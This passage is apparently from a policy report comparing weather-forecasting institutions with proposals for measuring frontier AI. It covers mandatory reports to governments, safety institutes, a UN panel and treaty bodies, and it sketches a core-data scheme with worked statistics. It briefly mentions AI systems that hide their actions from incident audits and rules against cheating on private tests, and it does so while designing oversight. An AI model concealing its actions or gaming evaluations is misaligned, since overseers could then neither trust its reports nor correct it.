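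Machine-learned weather models forecast from patterns in past data rather than from equations. Developers trained them on hundreds of thousands of hourly states of an atmosphere whose laws don't change. By contrast, METR had measured only a few dozen AI models by early 2026, and developers changed how they built those models along the way. More data would help people who forecast AI, but they are unlikely to have enough for a comparable learned model soon.

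### From public information to required reports

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI continuously in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), published before ChatGPT was released. They wanted governments to test AI products for harms such as bias, follow research through publications and benchmarks, and judge how mature AI was in fields that matter to policy. They thought governments should run the core of this work themselves, partly because private projects may not last. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a particular part of government, to avoid creating a measurement body whose results nobody used.

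In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. This could serve as a precedent, because one public body applied the same test to many companies' products, which is close to what weather centres do with common scores.

In a footnote, however, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could get. They allowed for some confidential sharing between industry and government about security threats. This limit mattered less to forecasters in 2021, because AI researchers published much of their work. Today it would stop governments from collecting most of the information forecasters lack, including test results for unreleased models and figures on how much research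 AI does inside the companies.

The two researchers predicted that without monitoring, the information gap between governments and companies would widen, which seems right. They also thought companies would probably pay for measurement that served their commercial interests. This has happened only in part, since METR gets most of its funding from philanthropies.

Jack Clark, one of the two, works at Anthropic. In September 2026 he, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and their co-authors made a proposal that goes well beyond the customer limit. Their intelligence-explosion paper asks policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that companies use new systems for their own research first, so much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies.

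The reports would help governments judge whether a runaway acceleration is likely, notice if one starts, and see how well people still oversee the systems. The paper also suggests that governments consider requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a system internally, or placing independent experts inside companies, which it compares to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. The support of people at two leading developers makes such rules look more feasible, but it doesn't commit either company to them.

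### Proposals for pooled institutions

Many proposals for joint AI institutions take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a "CERN for AI" could supply computing power to any large AI research project, work on public goods such as clean energy, or concentrate on making AI safe.

The most detailed European proposal is for an institution that would build AI systems. *CERN for AI*, a report by the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes spending €30–35 billion on computing over three years. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* recommends an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking and says member countries would keep ultimate control. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join EU members from the start.

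A measurement centre would need far less than that sum, which comes to roughly 50 times ECMWF's income each year. CERN is also an imperfect model. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards or benchmarks. ECMWF is a closer model, since it makes forecasts and acts as a lead centre for common scores.

ECMWF's founders had observations but lacked money and computers, whereas people who measure AI mainly lack access to the models. If 20 countries paid for an excellent testing centre, it would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the fusion project ITER, which would obtain models through agreements with leading developers. Developers would still be giving access voluntarily, as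 they do now.

A treaty could instead create a right to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But treaties bind only the states that join, and the agency would have little to inspect without the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts their shares of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 and 15 per cent respectively.

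Treaties also take a long time to set up. ECMWF's took eight years from the first study to entry into force, while METR's whole series of time horizons covers only about seven years.

### Which body could do the work

| Body | Access | Independence | Continuity | Common method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend trackers | Released models, and more by invitation | No government control, but some need developers' help | Several years of data, without guaranteed funding | Consistent within each series | Fast and detailed, except for private data |
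| AI safety institutes | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Part of a government | Public budgets, but changing missions | Optional joint guidance | Selective |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | Members serve in a personal capacity | Yearly reports | Reviews other people's measurements | Public reports |
| Treaty-based centre | Possibly a legal right, for developers in member states | Answers to many governments | Hard to close, but slow to found | Could bind all members | Could be a duty |

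Trend trackers have done best at publishing. They can release a result within days, and other researchers can reanalyse much of their data. They are weakest on access, because a developer that dislikes a tracker's findings can stop inviting it.

The safety institutes have better access, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists £100 million for the British institute until 2030. But the American institute has stopped publishing its research, so money and access don't guarantee that forecasters learn anything. Several institutes reporting by the same rules would be harder for one government to silence.

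The UN panel is better suited to explaining results than to producing them. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke also notes that the climate panel takes six to seven years over each cycle of assessments. The AI panel's yearly reports are much faster, and it can publish short briefs in between, though these get less scientific scrutiny. Even a yearly report is too slow for a figure that doubles every few months.

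Governments negotiated hard over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, and richer countries opposed this. The founding resolution left the panel to work out its own procedures. According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. That is too few to control the findings, but enough to make clear rules on conflicts of interest important.

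A treaty-based centre looks best in the table partly because none exists, and its advantages depend on terms that governments might refuse. The most practical arrangement for the next few years is probably to divide the work. National laws would require developers to report to their own country's safety institute, the institutes would use common definitions, and one of them would act as a lead centre and publish the results. Trend trackers could then build on the published results, and the UN panel could explain them to governments that have no institute. If this arrangement worked, a treaty could later make it harder to abandon.

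### A short list of core data for AI

Suppose this arrangement required five frontier developers to report four kinds of core data. The details below are one possible design, with invented deadlines and amounts.

| Core data | What the developer provides | What the public gets | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in each training run above $10^{25}$, every quarter | Industry total after three months; company figures after a year | Auditors compare it with computer logs, chip purchases and electricity use |
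| Results on a common private test set | Access to its most capable internal model, every quarter | Scores after three months, or on release if sooner | The institute runs the tests and fixes rules on cheating in advance |
| AI's share of research work | Records of research tasks, every quarter | Each company's share, with its uncertainty, after three months | Auditors choose tasks at random and rate them by a common definition |
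| Incidents | A report within 72 hours, and total hours of AI work every quarter | Quarterly counts by severity; details after a fix | Auditors search a random sample of logs |

Quarterly reports would show a change of pace within about two quarters. If the doubling time of the time horizon fell from eight months to four, the horizon should double 1.5 times over six months instead of 0.75 times. If each measurement has a typical error of a quarter of a doubling, the difference between two measurements has an error of 0.35. The extra 0.75 is about twice that error, so the change would be noticeable after two quarters. Governments would know at once, and the public three months later. With yearly tests, detecting the change could take well over a year.

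The institutes could replace a fifth of the private tasks every quarter and run old and new tasks on the same models to link the scores. Publishing the retired tasks would let other researchers look for faults in them. The institutes should also keep each model's score on each task, so that someone who later invents a better formula can apply it to the old results.

Auditors would need a moderate sample to estimate AI's share of research. If AI leads 26 per cent of a company's research tasks and the auditors rate 400 tasks chosen at random, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.26\times0.74/400}$, or 2.2 percentage points. They could reliably detect a rise of seven points between two quarters, but not a rise of two points. A common definition of "leads" matters more than a larger sample, because without one, two companies could label the same work differently.

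Counts of incidents are harder to interpret, since better monitoring finds more of them. Two separate searches can show how many both have missed. If a company finds $n_1$ incidents in a set of logs, auditors find $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

If the company's list has 40 incidents, the auditors' list has 30, and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 60. The two searches found 50 different incidents, so they missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, because both searches may miss the same incidents when an AI system hides its actions well. Auditors also need to know the hours of AI work to calculate the incident rate. If incidents double while hours quadruple, the rate halves.

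Governments and developers could share the cost. States might pay half in proportion to national income, as ECMWF's members do, and developers the other half in proportion to their revenue $R_j$ from AI. If the total budget is $B$, developer $j$ pays

$$d_j=\frac{B}{2}\,\frac{R_j}{\sum_k R_k}$$

If developers and states each covered half of a $60 million annual budget, a developer with 40 per cent of the revenue would pay $12 million, and a state with a fifth of the members' combined income would pay $6 million. A levy on training compute would give companies a reason to under-report it, whereas auditors already check revenue for other purposes. Fixing the budget for several years would make it harder for funders to punish an institute for an unwelcome result.

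### Which forecasts would improve

| Core data | Forecasts they would sharpen | Forecasts they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the next models, and how much progress comes from scale | The date of a breakthrough in training methods |
| Private test results | Next year's scores on similar tasks | Effects on employment, and ability at work that is hard to mark |
| AI's share of research work | How soon developers will automate more of their research | How long any acceleration will last |
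| Incidents | The frequency of familiar kinds of failure | The chance of a first catastrophe |

The benefit also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Measure its error in doublings of the time horizon, so that an error of one doubling means a factor of two. If $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty about the present level and $\sigma_g$ the uncertainty about the growth rate, in doublings a year, the typical error after $T$ years is

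$$\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+T^2\sigma_g^2}$$

before any surprises. With $\sigma_0=1$ and $\sigma_g=0.8$, the error is about 1.1 doublings at six months and 2.6 at three years. Better tests that reduced $\sigma_0$ to 0.3 would halve the six-month error but leave the three-year error at 2.4. To halve the three-year error as well, forecasters would need a growth rate twice as certain, which takes years of comparable results.

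In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting state grow, so better observations improve forecasts for the following week. When forecasters extend a trend in AI, an error in their estimate of its present level doesn't grow in this way. Core data would therefore help most with forecasts for the next few months, and a new method or law could still make longer ones wrong. The data also wouldn't settle disagreements over when AGI will arrive, as long as forecasters define AGI differently.

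AI's share of research work could mislead forecasters even if auditors measured it perfectly. Suppose AI does a fraction $a$ of the work 50 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed, one task after another. Research then becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-a+a/50}$$

times as fast. If the share rises from 26 to 35 per cent, the speed rises from 1.3 to 1.5 times the original. If it rises from 90 to 99 per cent, also nine points, the speed jumps from 8.5 to 34 times. Chan and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which automating the last bottleneck barely changes the measure but greatly speeds up progress.

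Incident reports have the opposite weakness for forecasting disasters, because years may pass without one. A year without a catastrophe at five developers gives 20 quarterly results. Even if these were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk would still be about 14 per cent per developer per quarter. Near misses would provide more information, but only if forecasters knew how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe.

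To forecast how long an acceleration would last, researchers would need better estimates of $r$. According to Chan and colleagues, those estimates require data on how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Developers would probably resist publishing this breakdown. Governments could place it in a second category, like WMO's recommended data, and let approved researchers use it under confidentiality rules. Other forecasters could then use the resulting estimate of $r$, but they would have to trust the researchers who had seen the data.
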